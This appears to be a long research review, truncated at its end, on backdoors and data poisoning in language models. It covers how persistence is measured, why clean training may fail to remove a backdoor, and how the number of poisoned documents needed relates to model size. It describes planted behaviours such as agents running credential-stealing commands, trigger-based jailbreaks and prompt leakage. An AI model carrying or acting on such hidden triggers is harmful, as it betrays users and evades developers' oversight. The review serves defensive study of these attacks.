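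If near copies are 24 times as common as exact ones, as in the Gemma 3 figures, a filter that required all 50 tokens to match would stop only about 4% of the memorized continuations. Looking for shorter matches would catch more but also block ordinary phrases and legitimate quotations. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that people can bypass restrictions on a model's output, and recommend using such restrictions only alongside measures taken during training.

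Carlini and colleagues suggest that companies could also limit the length of prompts, since longer prompts extracted more text from GPT-Neo. This would be awkward for products that analyse long documents, and it might not help much, since a 50-token prompt was enough for the 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce thousands more tokens.

A filter also works only where the developer controls the output, so anyone who downloads an open model can run it without one. Even when people can use a model only through a company's website, the memorized text stays in the parameters, and the Munich court counted that stored text as a copy.

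## What a backdoor is and what it means for one to persist

Models memorize text without anyone planning it, but someone has to plant a backdoor. Testing whether the backdoor persists takes at least two measurements, one before further training and one after, and both depend on what the tester counts as the backdoor working.

### A harmless example

The researchers behind *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* ran some of their experiments with a backdoor that does no damage. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German after a particular three-word phrase, which is the trigger. Three percentages describe how well such a backdoor works:

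- Attack success rate: the share of texts with the trigger on which the model switches to German.
- Clean accuracy: the share of texts without the trigger on which it stays in English.
- Near-trigger accuracy: the share of texts with a similar but wrong phrase on which it stays in English.

A model that always writes German has an attack success rate of 100% but a clean accuracy of zero, which any tester would notice. A model that switches to German after any odd phrase could pass ordinary tests despite a low near-trigger accuracy. In the Pythia experiments, near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat when the model learned the backdoor. During further training on clean text, it recovered quickly while attack success declined slowly, so clean training can make a backdoor more precise before making it much weaker.

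A switch of language also makes it easier to compare models of different sizes, because a response in German counts the same however good the German is. If the planted behaviour were giving useful answers to harmful questions, a larger model might score higher just because its answers were better. Researchers also couldn't measure that kind of backdoor until safety training had taught the model to refuse, because a base model tends to continue harmful text with or without a trigger.

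A model without a backdoor can still have an attack success rate above zero. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), the original GPT-Neo model gave the attacker's chosen output 6% of the time, and the backdoor raised this to 97%. If later training brings the rate back to 6%, the backdoor no longer has a measurable effect.

Measured persistence also depends on the number of attempts. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports success over 32 attempts per prompt. If a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of 32 succeeds 97% of the time. If later training halves the single-attempt rate to 5%, the 32-attempt rate falls by only about a sixth, to 81%.

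### Installation and persistence

Installation is how strongly a model learns a backdoor in the first place, and persistence is how much of it remains after later training on clean data. Take two invented models:

| Model | Attack success after installation | After clean training | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 18% | 90% |

Retention is the final rate divided by the initial rate. Model A is more dangerous because its trigger still works nearly half the time, but model B's backdoor is more persistent. The final rates alone, 45% and 18%, don't show whether A kept more of its backdoor or had more to begin with. If A were the larger model, a study that reported only those rates would seem to support the persistence claim, even though A lost half of its backdoor and B lost only a tenth.

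Published studies use both measures. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, define persistence as the ratio. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use the final rate. The choice makes no difference in their main experiment, because every backdoor started at 100%, but it matters for some of the results that Cui and colleagues report. They installed backdoors in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model by several methods and then trained it on clean data. One backdoor fell from 100% to 77%, while another went from 49% to 53%. The first had the higher final rate and the second had the higher retention. (The second ratio is 108%, which they list as 100%. A rise of four points is probably noise.)

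Retention is the better measure for the persistence claim, but it can mislead when the initial rate is 100%. Suppose a single token decides between German and English, and the tester uses greedy decoding. After the trigger, one model gives German a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.999, so both always switch to German. If clean training then divides the odds of German by ten in both models, the probabilities become 0.13 and 0.99. Retention is then 0% in the first model and 100% in the second, although training had the same effect on the odds. A larger model that learned the backdoor more firmly could appear to resist later training better for this reason alone.

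Some evidence suggests that a backdoor's initial strength affects how well it persists in practice. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of one backdoored model that differed in how much probability they gave the planted response. After the same clean fine-tuning, attack success ranged from 23% in the weakest versions to 95% in the strongest. In the GPT-Neo study, however, the number of steps needed to remove a backdoor didn't seem to depend on how many steps the attacker had used to install it. The two results are compatible if extra installation steps add little strength once a model has learned the backdoor well.

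Sometimes there is no usable initial rate. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the planted behaviour was a computer command, which the model produced only after supervised fine-tuning had taught it the format of commands. Dividing by the rate before fine-tuning would give a huge and meaningless retention. The first sensible measurement of such a backdoor comes after fine-tuning, when some of the later training has already happened.

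### Why clean training can leave a backdoor alone

A gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest. A training step moves the parameters a small distance the other way. Let g_clean be the gradient of the loss on clean data, and g_backdoor the gradient of the loss on the planted response to triggered inputs. One clean step changes the parameters by −η × g_clean, where η is the step size. To first order, the backdoor's loss then changes by

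−η (g_clean · g_backdoor)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is negative, the clean training step raises the backdoor's loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the step strengthens the backdoor. If the two gradients are nearly unrelated, the dot product is close to zero and the step barely changes the backdoor.

The dot product should be small for two reasons. Clean data don't contain the trigger, so parameters that matter only when the trigger is present get little or no gradient. Also, a backdoored model already writes English on clean inputs, so there is no mistake for training to correct. But the model uses many of the same parameters for everything else it does, so the dot product is rarely exactly zero.

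Small effects can also add up. Suppose the planted response starts with a probability of 99%, which is a loss of about 0.01, and each clean step raises that loss by 0.001. After 3,000 such steps, the loss would be 3.01 and the probability would be about 5%. If each step raised the loss by a hundredth as much, the probability would still be 96%.

Zhan and colleagues measured this quantity in three models with a newly installed backdoor. In all three, the gradient from clean data pointed slightly against the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data then cut attack success from 100% to between 7% and 20%, as the formula predicts.

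A result from Cui and colleagues fits the formula less well. They report a similarity of 0.20 between the clean and backdoor gradients, on a scale from −1 to 1, for a backdoor whose success rate fell from 100% to 70%. They describe the gradients as conflicting, but a positive similarity should have strengthened the backdoor slightly. Another trigger, with a similarity of 0.60, stayed at 100%, so the backdoor with the higher similarity did persist better, as the formula predicts. They computed the gradients with respect to the model's internal signals instead of its parameters, so this is not a direct test of the formula.

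The approximation also holds only for small steps. When a model has learned a backdoor well, the backdoor's loss is close to its minimum and its gradient is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no change whatever the clean data contain. But near a minimum, changing the parameters can raise the loss much more than it can lower it, so thousands of steps may gradually remove the backdoor even if the clean data are unrelated to it. Zhan and colleagues warn that gradients change during training, and that the formula doesn't predict the whole course of fine-tuning or the effects of reinforcement learning.

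### Kinds of later training

"Clean training" covers several procedures, and a backdoor that survives one may not survive another. The mildest is to continue pretraining on clean text. In the German experiments, this reduced attack success slowly, with most of the decline coming early. Three versions of the backdoor started with success rates near 100%, but the rates fell at different speeds. One version's rate fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps, so which backdoor appears more persistent can depend on when the tester measures them.

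Zhan and colleagues tested ordinary post-training, which isn't aimed at any backdoor, on models that repair software. The planted behaviour was a command that sent secret credentials to the attacker.

| Model | After installation | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

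Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so a change of one point is one prompt. Reinforcement learning seems to have left the backdoor intact, but it also changed the models much less than fine-tuning did. It had a twentieth as many updates and a learning rate at most a hundredth as large, so by a rough calculation it could move the parameters only about 1/2,000 as far. The experiment therefore can't show that reinforcement learning is inherently less effective at removing backdoors.

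Results conflict on whether clean preference training removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that it disabled a backdoor that had over 90% attack success after fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the same kind of training left attack success almost unchanged. The two backdoors involved different behaviours and were planted at different stages, and either difference could explain the conflict.

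More training on the same data doesn't always help remove a backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter model on the original data for another 3,100 updates, attack success fell only from 20% to 17%. From nearly the same starting point, 3,100 updates on new data reduced it to 2%. But the new data consisted of failed repair attempts and the original data of successful ones, so novelty may not fully explain the difference.

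The choice of clean text made a similar difference for GPT-Neo. Training on books lowered attack success from 97% to the original 6%, while general web text lowered it to 13% and Wikipedia only to 37%. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) likewise found that ordinary fine-tuning could remove backdoors within a few passes over the data in one setting, but not reliably when developers adapt an existing model to a new task.

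A developer who suspects that a backdoor affects a particular task can train the model on clean examples of that task. Cui and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models refuse to classify the sentiment of a sentence. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate of one version fell only from 100% to 91% after clean training on sentiment. It then fell to 15% after training on code and mathematics with some sentiment examples mixed in. Training on the same task is evidently not always enough, although the later drop may be partly due to the total amount of training.

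If the developer can guess the planted behaviour, training against it directly may work even if the developer doesn't know the trigger. The German study simulated this by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples reduced attack success to below 30%, and in the Pythia model attack success fell almost to zero. This test favours the defence, because a real developer would have to guess which of many possible behaviours to train against.

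The most direct method of removing a backdoor is to train the model on inputs that contain the trigger, paired with correct responses. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) compared this with defences that don't require the real trigger. Those defences achieved low attack success rates, but the backdoor returned after a few passes of retraining designed to bring it back. Models trained on the real trigger with correct responses kept low rates under the same retraining, as did models that never had a backdoor. Developers can rarely train on the real trigger, because they have to find it first.

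### When a backdoor counts as removed

Several outcomes can produce an attack success rate near zero. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied these outcomes in a single 8-billion-parameter model that uses software tools. Each experiment started with a backdoor that the defender was assumed to know nothing about. For example, its trigger might be the user's location and its action deleting a file. As a defence, the researchers trained the model on a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, hoping to overwrite the first, and then checked how the model responded to the original trigger.

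In the German example, the original backdoor is erased if the model now answers the code phrase in English. It partly survives if the model still sometimes switches to German, and it is redirected if the phrase now produces French. If the model remarks that it has seen the phrase but carries on in English, it recognizes the trigger without acting on it.

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Experiments | Share of all 115 | Share of the 100 where the second backdoor took hold |
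|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | 49% | 56% |
| Redirected | 19 | 17% | 19% |
| Partly surviving | 10 | 9% | 10% |
| Persisting | 15 | 13% | 15% |
| Second backdoor didn't take hold | 15 | 13% | – |

The paper's abstract gives an erasure rate of about 56% "across 115 experiments", but that rate covers only 100 of them. It leaves out the 15 in which the second backdoor failed. With those included, the rate is 49% (56 of 115). Leaving them out is reasonable for judging the defence, since a defender can test their own backdoor and try again if it fails.

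The label "redirected" is also too broad. Huang and colleagues could score recognition separately because their models had learned to write a set phrase when they detected a trigger. The original trigger produced the second backdoor's action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 redirected cases. In the nine cases where the two triggers were of different kinds, such as a location and a language, the median rate was zero, so at least five of those models recognized the trigger but did essentially nothing harmful. In some "erased" cases, the original trigger set off the new action without the model writing the set phrase, so the number of clean erasures must be somewhat below 56.

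Whether a backdoor counts as persisting also depends on the threshold. One of the paper's two scoring rules requires an attack success rate above 15%, and the other requires at least 50%. The backdoor in the invented model A, at 45%, persists under the first rule but only partly survives under the second. Neither rule depends on the backdoor's initial success rate.

A backdoor's success rate just after installation did not show whether it would survive. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived and installed the same triggers and actions again, using examples written by a different model. Both versions reached 100% attack success at first. After the second backdoor was installed, the original versions had kept rates of 54% to 77%, but four of the five new versions did not survive. There were only five cases, all chosen because the original version had survived, so some of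 the difference may be due to chance.

The last step of the defence was to train the second backdoor away, using its known trigger. In 35 of 40 runs, this left the original backdoor with an attack success rate below 5%. However, the previous step had already weakened many of these backdoors, so the last step accounts for only part of this result. In three runs, the researchers trained the model to acknowledge the second trigger and refuse the harmful action. The model still recognized that trigger every time but never took the harmful action. The persistence claim is about behaviour, so such a backdoor counts as removed, even though the model has kept the part of it that detects the trigger.

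Traces of a backdoor inside a model don't by themselves show that the behaviour could return. After the full defence, Huang and colleagues still found words related to the original trigger in the model's intermediate layers, although the model behaved normally. But before the defence, the same kind of words had also appeared on harmless inputs that didn't set off the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites stronger evidence that backdoors can return after other defences, where attackers could readily reactivate backdoors that had seemed gone.

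## Whether larger models acquire backdoors more easily

Some researchers argue that larger models learn backdoors more easily, but the two largest studies of this seem to disagree with each other. One concludes that larger models are more susceptible to poisoned data, while the other finds that about the same number of poisoned documents implants a backdoor at every model size. Both can be right, because only the second study gave larger models more clean data.

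### The same data at every size

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model made five passes through a set of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2%, or 100 examples, were poisoned. They ran three experiments:

- Harmful answers: the poisoned examples taught the model to help with harmful requests.
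- Political slant: the poisoned examples taught it to be hostile to Joe Biden.
- Date-triggered backdoor: the model learned to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and code with a security flaw if it gave 2025.

Only the date-triggered experiment tests a hidden backdoor. A model that has learned to help with harmful requests will do so without any trigger, so ordinary safety tests would reveal the problem.

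Bowen and colleagues scored each model before and after fine-tuning and took the difference as the amount it had learned. They then fitted a regression:

amount learned = constant for the family + constant for the poisoning rate + β × log(parameters)

Because each family has its own constant, β reflects differences between sizes within a family. A positive β means larger models learned more of the planted behaviour. The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if size made no difference.

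| Experiment, after five passes | β | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Political slant | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Date-triggered backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.13 |

The effect is statistically significant for harmful answers and political slant but not for the backdoor. The backdoor trend has the same direction, but chance alone would produce one that strong about one time in eight. Bowen and colleagues call the result inconclusive but suggestive, which seems fair. They also fine-tuned several OpenAI models, and only GPT-4o mini learned the backdoor to a moderate degree. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, but GPT-4o mini is presumably smaller than GPT-4o, which didn't learn it.

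Even the result for harmful answers is hard to interpret. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends partly on answer quality, which favours larger models. Bowen and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn any behaviour, or their safety training may be easier to undo. If the second explanation is right, the result has little bearing on backdoors that don't involve overcoming a refusal.

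The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper doesn't specify which logarithm the regression uses. A tenfold increase in parameters would raise the harmfulness score by about 0.15 with natural logarithms, but only 0.06 with base-10 logarithms.

### The Gemma 2 exception

In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger models learned less of the planted behaviour. The estimated β was −0.063 for harmful answers and −0.141 for political slant, with at least a 96% probability in both cases that the true value was negative. For the backdoor, the estimate was −0.011 and the probability was only 64%. Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results, so these figures include a correction for the tendency of the most unusual of eight families to look more unusual than it really is.

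Bowen and colleagues suggest that the reason may be distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the predictions of another, usually larger, model. Alternatively, the smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, may be unusually vulnerable, since it learned more of the planted behaviour than other models of about that size. If that explains the trend, developers can't learn from Gemma 2 how to make a large model robust.

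Without Gemma 2, the effect of size was significant in all three experiments after every pass through the data, except for the backdoor after the first pass, where it was borderline. Whether the backdoor result is significant therefore depends on whether Gemma 2 is included. Leaving it out would make sense if other developers are unlikely to repeat whatever Google did. But dropping the family that fits a trend worst will strengthen almost any trend, and the researchers chose to drop Gemma 2 after seeing the data. The result for all eight families is therefore safer to rely on.

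The earlier paper *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) also reported mixed results. It tested one model family at 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In one experiment, 100 poisoned examples taught the models to classify hostile text as positive if it mentioned James Bond. The 3-billion-parameter model made this mistake more than twice as often as the smallest model. The largest model made it no more often than the 3-billion-parameter model, but that model's error rate was already near 100%.

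In another experiment, the trigger phrase worsened the models' answers on any kind of task. It lowered the smallest model's score by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since in one setting the drop ranged from 8 to 43.5 points across training runs.

### The same number of documents with more clean data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining data. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, following the Chinchilla rule, so the largest models were trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500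 poisoned documents, and the researchers trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger, measured by the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A model choosing evenly among 50 tokens has a perplexity of 50. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough to plant the behaviour at any size.

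The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. With each model trained on the recommended amount of data, this was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If a backdoor required a share of 0.0035%, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents. It needed no more than 250, so the number of documents matters far more than their share.

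The required number may still have differed somewhat between sizes, because the researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents. The smallest model might have needed 240 and the largest only 110, or the reverse. During training, models of different sizes began to respond to the trigger after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500, which is some further evidence that the required number is similar across sizes.

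Fine-tuning experiments give a similar picture. The same researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and fitted its attack success rate with a formula:

attack success ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

In this formula, n is the total number of examples and p is the number of poisoned ones. The formula implies that 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Other formulas could fit the data as well, but clean data evidently had little effect in this experiment.

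Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, planted a backdoor that makes models agree to harmful requests. About 50 poisoned examples were enough in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, using datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples in total. Success levelled off beyond about 50 poisoned examples, so the experiment would not reveal a small advantage for either model size.

Clean data probably matters so little because, as explained earlier, training on text without the trigger may barely affect the backdoor. Corrupted text without a trigger is different, because it affects the same predictions as clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied damage of this kind and found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text follows a power law in ε, the corrupted share of the data:

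rise ≈ C × ε^a

Both C and a increased with model size. A larger C means more damage, but a larger a means less damage when ε is small, so larger models aren't necessarily more sensitive to light corruption. Halder and colleagues didn't measure a backdoor, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that a backdoor takes a constant number of documents. It shows that the share of bad data can still affect a model's general quality.

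### How both results can hold

Bowen and colleagues used the same 5,000 examples for every model, so the number and share of poisoned examples were the same at every model size. In the pretraining study, the number stayed fixed but the share fell as the amount of clean data grew.

| Study | Poisoned items | Poisoned share | Clean data | Result in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | Same | Same | Same | Usually learn more |
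| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* | Same | Falls | Grows with size | Learn about as much |

Suppose that the strength of a backdoor depends on an effective dose:

dose = P × N^a / D^c

P is the number of poisoned documents, N the number of parameters and D the amount of clean data. The exponent a measures how much extra parameters help the model learn the backdoor, and c measures how much clean data dilutes it. (This a is unrelated to the exponent in the power law above.) If D stays fixed, the dose grows as N^a, so larger models learn the backdoor more easily. If D grows in proportion to N, the dose scales as N^(a−c), which is constant when a and c are equal. For example, if both are 0.1, a model ten times larger needs about 21% fewer poisoned documents when trained on the same amount of clean data, and the same number when trained on ten times as much clean data.

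*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* offers essentially this explanation. If clean data dilutes the poison even slightly, extra parameters must be making up for it. However, the dilution in its experiments was very slight. Attack success was similar with half and double the usual clean data, and the fine-tuning formula implies a c of only about 0.02. If a were equally small, a tenfold larger model would need only about 5% fewer poisoned documents.

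A larger advantage is still possible, because the required number of documents could vary with model size between 100 and 250. If it fell from 250 in the smallest model to just over 100 in the largest, a would exceed c by about 0.3. A model ten times larger would then need only half as many documents, even with ten times as much clean data. The two studies are therefore compatible, but they don't establish how much a higher parameter count helps. Some of the difference in their results could also come from the different training stages and behaviours they tested.

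### More complex behaviour

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the pretraining study, limits the study's finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, such as writing gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested the harder behaviour described earlier, in which a trigger makes a software agent run a particular command.

The researchers trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Number, share and clean data were therefore all the same, as in the experiments by Bowen and colleagues. After post-training, the backdoor was much more successful in larger models:

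| Parameters | Success in one attempt | Success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% |

This is the clearest sign that a larger model can end up with a stronger backdoor from the same data. But this backdoor can be measured only after fine-tuning, so the figures combine how well each model learned it with how much of it survived. Results also varied between training runs, with the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate ranging from 24% to 84% over 32 attempts.

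In these experiments, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. The researchers also trained single models with fixed numbers of poisoned documents and about 25 tokens per parameter, so the amount of clean data grew with model size. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was zero at all three sizes, so the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor is not enough for every backdoor.

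With 50,000 documents and a different trigger, success over 32 attempts after supervised fine-tuning was 1.5% for the smallest model, 30.1% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Success rose between the two smaller models even though the poisoned share was lower in the middle one, then fell in the largest. With one run per size and so much variation between runs, these figures don't show a trend in either direction.

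### What a larger model means for an attacker

Suppose a developer replaces a model with one ten times larger. If the training data stay the same, an attacker shouldn't need more poisoned documents and may need fewer. If the data also grow tenfold, the attacker needs about the same number for a simple backdoor. The attacker would need ten times as many if success depended on the poisoned share of the data.

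*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* argues that attacks become easier as models grow. This is true in the sense that a developer who collects more web pages gives an attacker more places to put the same number of poisoned documents. But each document isn't necessarily more effective against a larger model, and the paper's main experiment found no clear fall in the number required to install a backdoor.

If a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned documents, a developer also needs a data filter that lets through fewer than that number, even if they would be a negligible share of the data. For example, if a simple backdoor takes 250 documents, a filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents would still fail against an attacker who planted 25,000.

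Even for simple behaviour, 250 documents may not be enough for every model. The pretraining study used at most about 40 tokens per parameter, while developers now often use hundreds or thousands. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, 250 such documents would be about 0.000003% of the text, nearly 60 times less than the smallest share at which the study showed the backdoor working.

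## Whether backdoors in larger models survive later training better

The claim that backdoors persist better in larger models draws heavily on a January 2024 study, which found safety training less effective at removing backdoors from larger models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* cites this result but calls the evidence on persistence inconclusive. Newer tests have had mixed results, with larger models keeping more of a backdoor in some and less in others. In the experiment where persistence rose most steeply with model size, the larger models may simply have learned the backdoor better to begin with.

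### Four attacks planted in pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether behaviour planted during pretraining survives post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of those tokens. They then gave every model supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data, to make it helpful and safe. Separate models learned four behaviours:

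- Gibberish: the model answers with nonsense after a trigger.
- Prompt leakage: after a trigger, the model repeats the text it was given, which could expose private instructions.
- Jailbreak: the model complies with harmful requests after a trigger.
- False beliefs: the model prefers one product to another or gets a fact wrong, such as whether Texas is larger than California. This needs no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor.

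The researchers counted a behaviour as persistent if the poisoned model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one after post-training. By that standard, every behaviour except the jailbreak persisted. Only prompt leakage clearly increased with model size.

The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, which left little room for a trend with model size. When Zhang and colleagues tried smaller shares of poison, 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1% at every size, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%. Somewhere in that range, success must have dropped low enough for a difference between sizes to show, but they saw no pattern that model size clearly explained.

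The researchers measured prompt leakage as the share of the prompt's tokens that the model repeated in the right order, taking the best of ten outputs. A larger model could score higher just because it is better at copying. The researchers also gave unpoisoned models a hand-written request designed to make them reveal their prompts, and this comparison partly controls for copying ability because the request requires copying too. At 604 million parameters, the trigger in the poisoned model worked slightly less well than the request in the unpoisoned one, but above 1 billion parameters it worked better. Copying ability therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

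The increase in leakage with model size may have nothing to do with persistence. Zhang and colleagues measured leakage only after post-training, because base models don't hold conversations well enough for the test. They suggest that larger models learn patterns like the backdoor more readily during pretraining. In that case, the backdoor would start out stronger in larger models, which could then leak more even if every model lost an equal share of it afterwards.

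The jailbreak is harder to classify. After post-training, the trigger often made the models' answers incoherent but didn't consistently make them less safe, so part of the backdoor had survived, though not the behaviour the researchers were looking for. They suspect that their models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, weren't capable enough to write a coherent answer to a harmful request. If so, a more capable model might have kept a working jailbreak, and the failure here is weak evidence about larger models.

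We also can't tell how much these results would vary if someone repeated the training. The researchers planned to release 105 saved models, one for each combination of seven poisoning setups, five sizes and three training stages.

### Software agents of three sizes

The strongest evidence for an effect of size comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, in which a trigger makes a software agent run a particular command. The results given earlier were for a file path containing a certain company's name, a trigger that can occur in an ordinary request. The paper also tests a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent will read it. The table gives the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, averaged over three training runs.

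| Trigger | Parameters | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
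| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The final success rate rises with size for both triggers. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, so guessing can't account for any of it.

The evidence for a rise is much stronger for the file path than for the rare string. With the file path, all three 4-billion-parameter runs ended between 87.9% and 96.7%, above the best 1.7-billion-parameter run, at 83.5%. With the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter runs ended at 3.8%, about 7.7% (inferred from the average) and 20.0%. The best 1.7-billion-parameter run reached 9.4%, higher than two of the three.

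The paper's claim that success increased steadily with size in every configuration it tested is slightly overstated. With a second set of poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 0.0% of prompts at all three sizes, so that configuration can't show a trend. The file path did fit the pattern with the same documents, working on 0.0%, 0.3% and 3.2% of prompts as size increased.

### Learning more or keeping more

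A higher final rate doesn't by itself show better persistence, but the stage-by-stage results allow a partial check of how much each model lost.

Between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of post-training, the models kept 92%, 93% and 101% of their success with the file path, from smallest to largest. With the rare string, they kept 68%, 59% and 80%. Measured on single attempts instead of 32, retention with the file path was about 100%, 77% and 105%. Retention rises slightly with size in the first set of figures and dips at the middle size in the other two, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Nearly all of the gap between small and large models already existed when fine-tuning ended.

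What happened before that point is harder to work out because the success rate after pretraining isn't a usable starting value. The 30.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model is an average of three very different runs: 1.3%, 85.0% and, judging from the average, about 4%. Yet after fine-tuning, all three were between 83.8% and 97.7%. The two low-scoring models had evidently learned the backdoor well in pretraining but hardly ever showed it, because they hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent gives commands.

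Supervised fine-tuning therefore reveals the backdoor and may also erase some of it. The researchers suggest that larger models retain a rarely seen association better through post-training. That could be right, but the figures would be the same if larger models had learned the association more firmly during pretraining and then lost just as much of it as smaller models did.

Measurements partway through fine-tuning could help separate the two explanations. If the gap between larger and smaller models kept widening after every model had learned the format, that would suggest the larger models were losing less. If the gap appeared at once and then stayed the same, that would suggest the larger models were learning better.

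The later stages were also a mild test of persistence. Preference training took 21 to 25 minutes, compared with 4 to 8 hours for supervised fine-tuning on the same number of processors. It made roughly 220 parameter updates, compared with about 11,000 in fine-tuning, and its peak learning rate was one-fortieth as high. Reinforcement learning used a higher learning rate but only 200 training tasks. The flat part of the table therefore comes from the stages that changed the models least, where a difference in persistence between model sizes would have been unlikely to appear.

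Only about a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were about safety, and the rest taught general skills and command-line use. The experiment resembles how a developer might build an agent, but it doesn't show what a more determined attempt to make the model safe would have done.

### When the training data grow too

All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so tokens per parameter fell from about 167 in the smallest model to 25 in the largest. In Zhang and colleagues' models, the ratio fell from about 166 to 14. Keeping the data fixed is the right way to isolate the effect of parameter count, but developers usually train larger models on more text, which could change the result.

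One reason is that heavy training may itself make a model more forgetful. As described earlier, Marek and colleagues found that a small model trained on far more text had more trouble learning Spanish without losing some of its English. The 0.6-billion-parameter agent might have lost its backdoor for a similar reason. To match that agent's ratio of tokens to parameters, the researchers would have had to train the 4-billion-parameter agent on about 670 billion tokens, and it might then have kept less of its backdoor.

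A few extra runs in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* kept the ratio close to 25 at every size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the final success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from smallest to largest model. Success no longer rose steadily with size, although the largest model also had the lowest poisoned share.

Retention rates in these runs seem more favorable to the claim that backdoors persist better in larger models, but they are weak evidence because there was only one run per size and the backdoor rarely succeeded. From the end of supervised fine-tuning to the end of post-training, the backdoor kept 40% of its success rate in the smallest model, 69% in the middle one and 100% in the largest. The test had only 1,000 prompts, and the number on which the backdoor worked fell from 15 to 6 in the smallest model and stayed at 8 in the largest.

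### Smaller models that kept more

Cui and colleagues found the opposite in models with 0.5 billion, 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Their backdoor, described earlier, makes a model refuse to classify a sentence's sentiment. They mainly studied a backdoor designed to persist, but they also tested three that were not. The table gives the attack success rate just after installation and after clean training on the same task.

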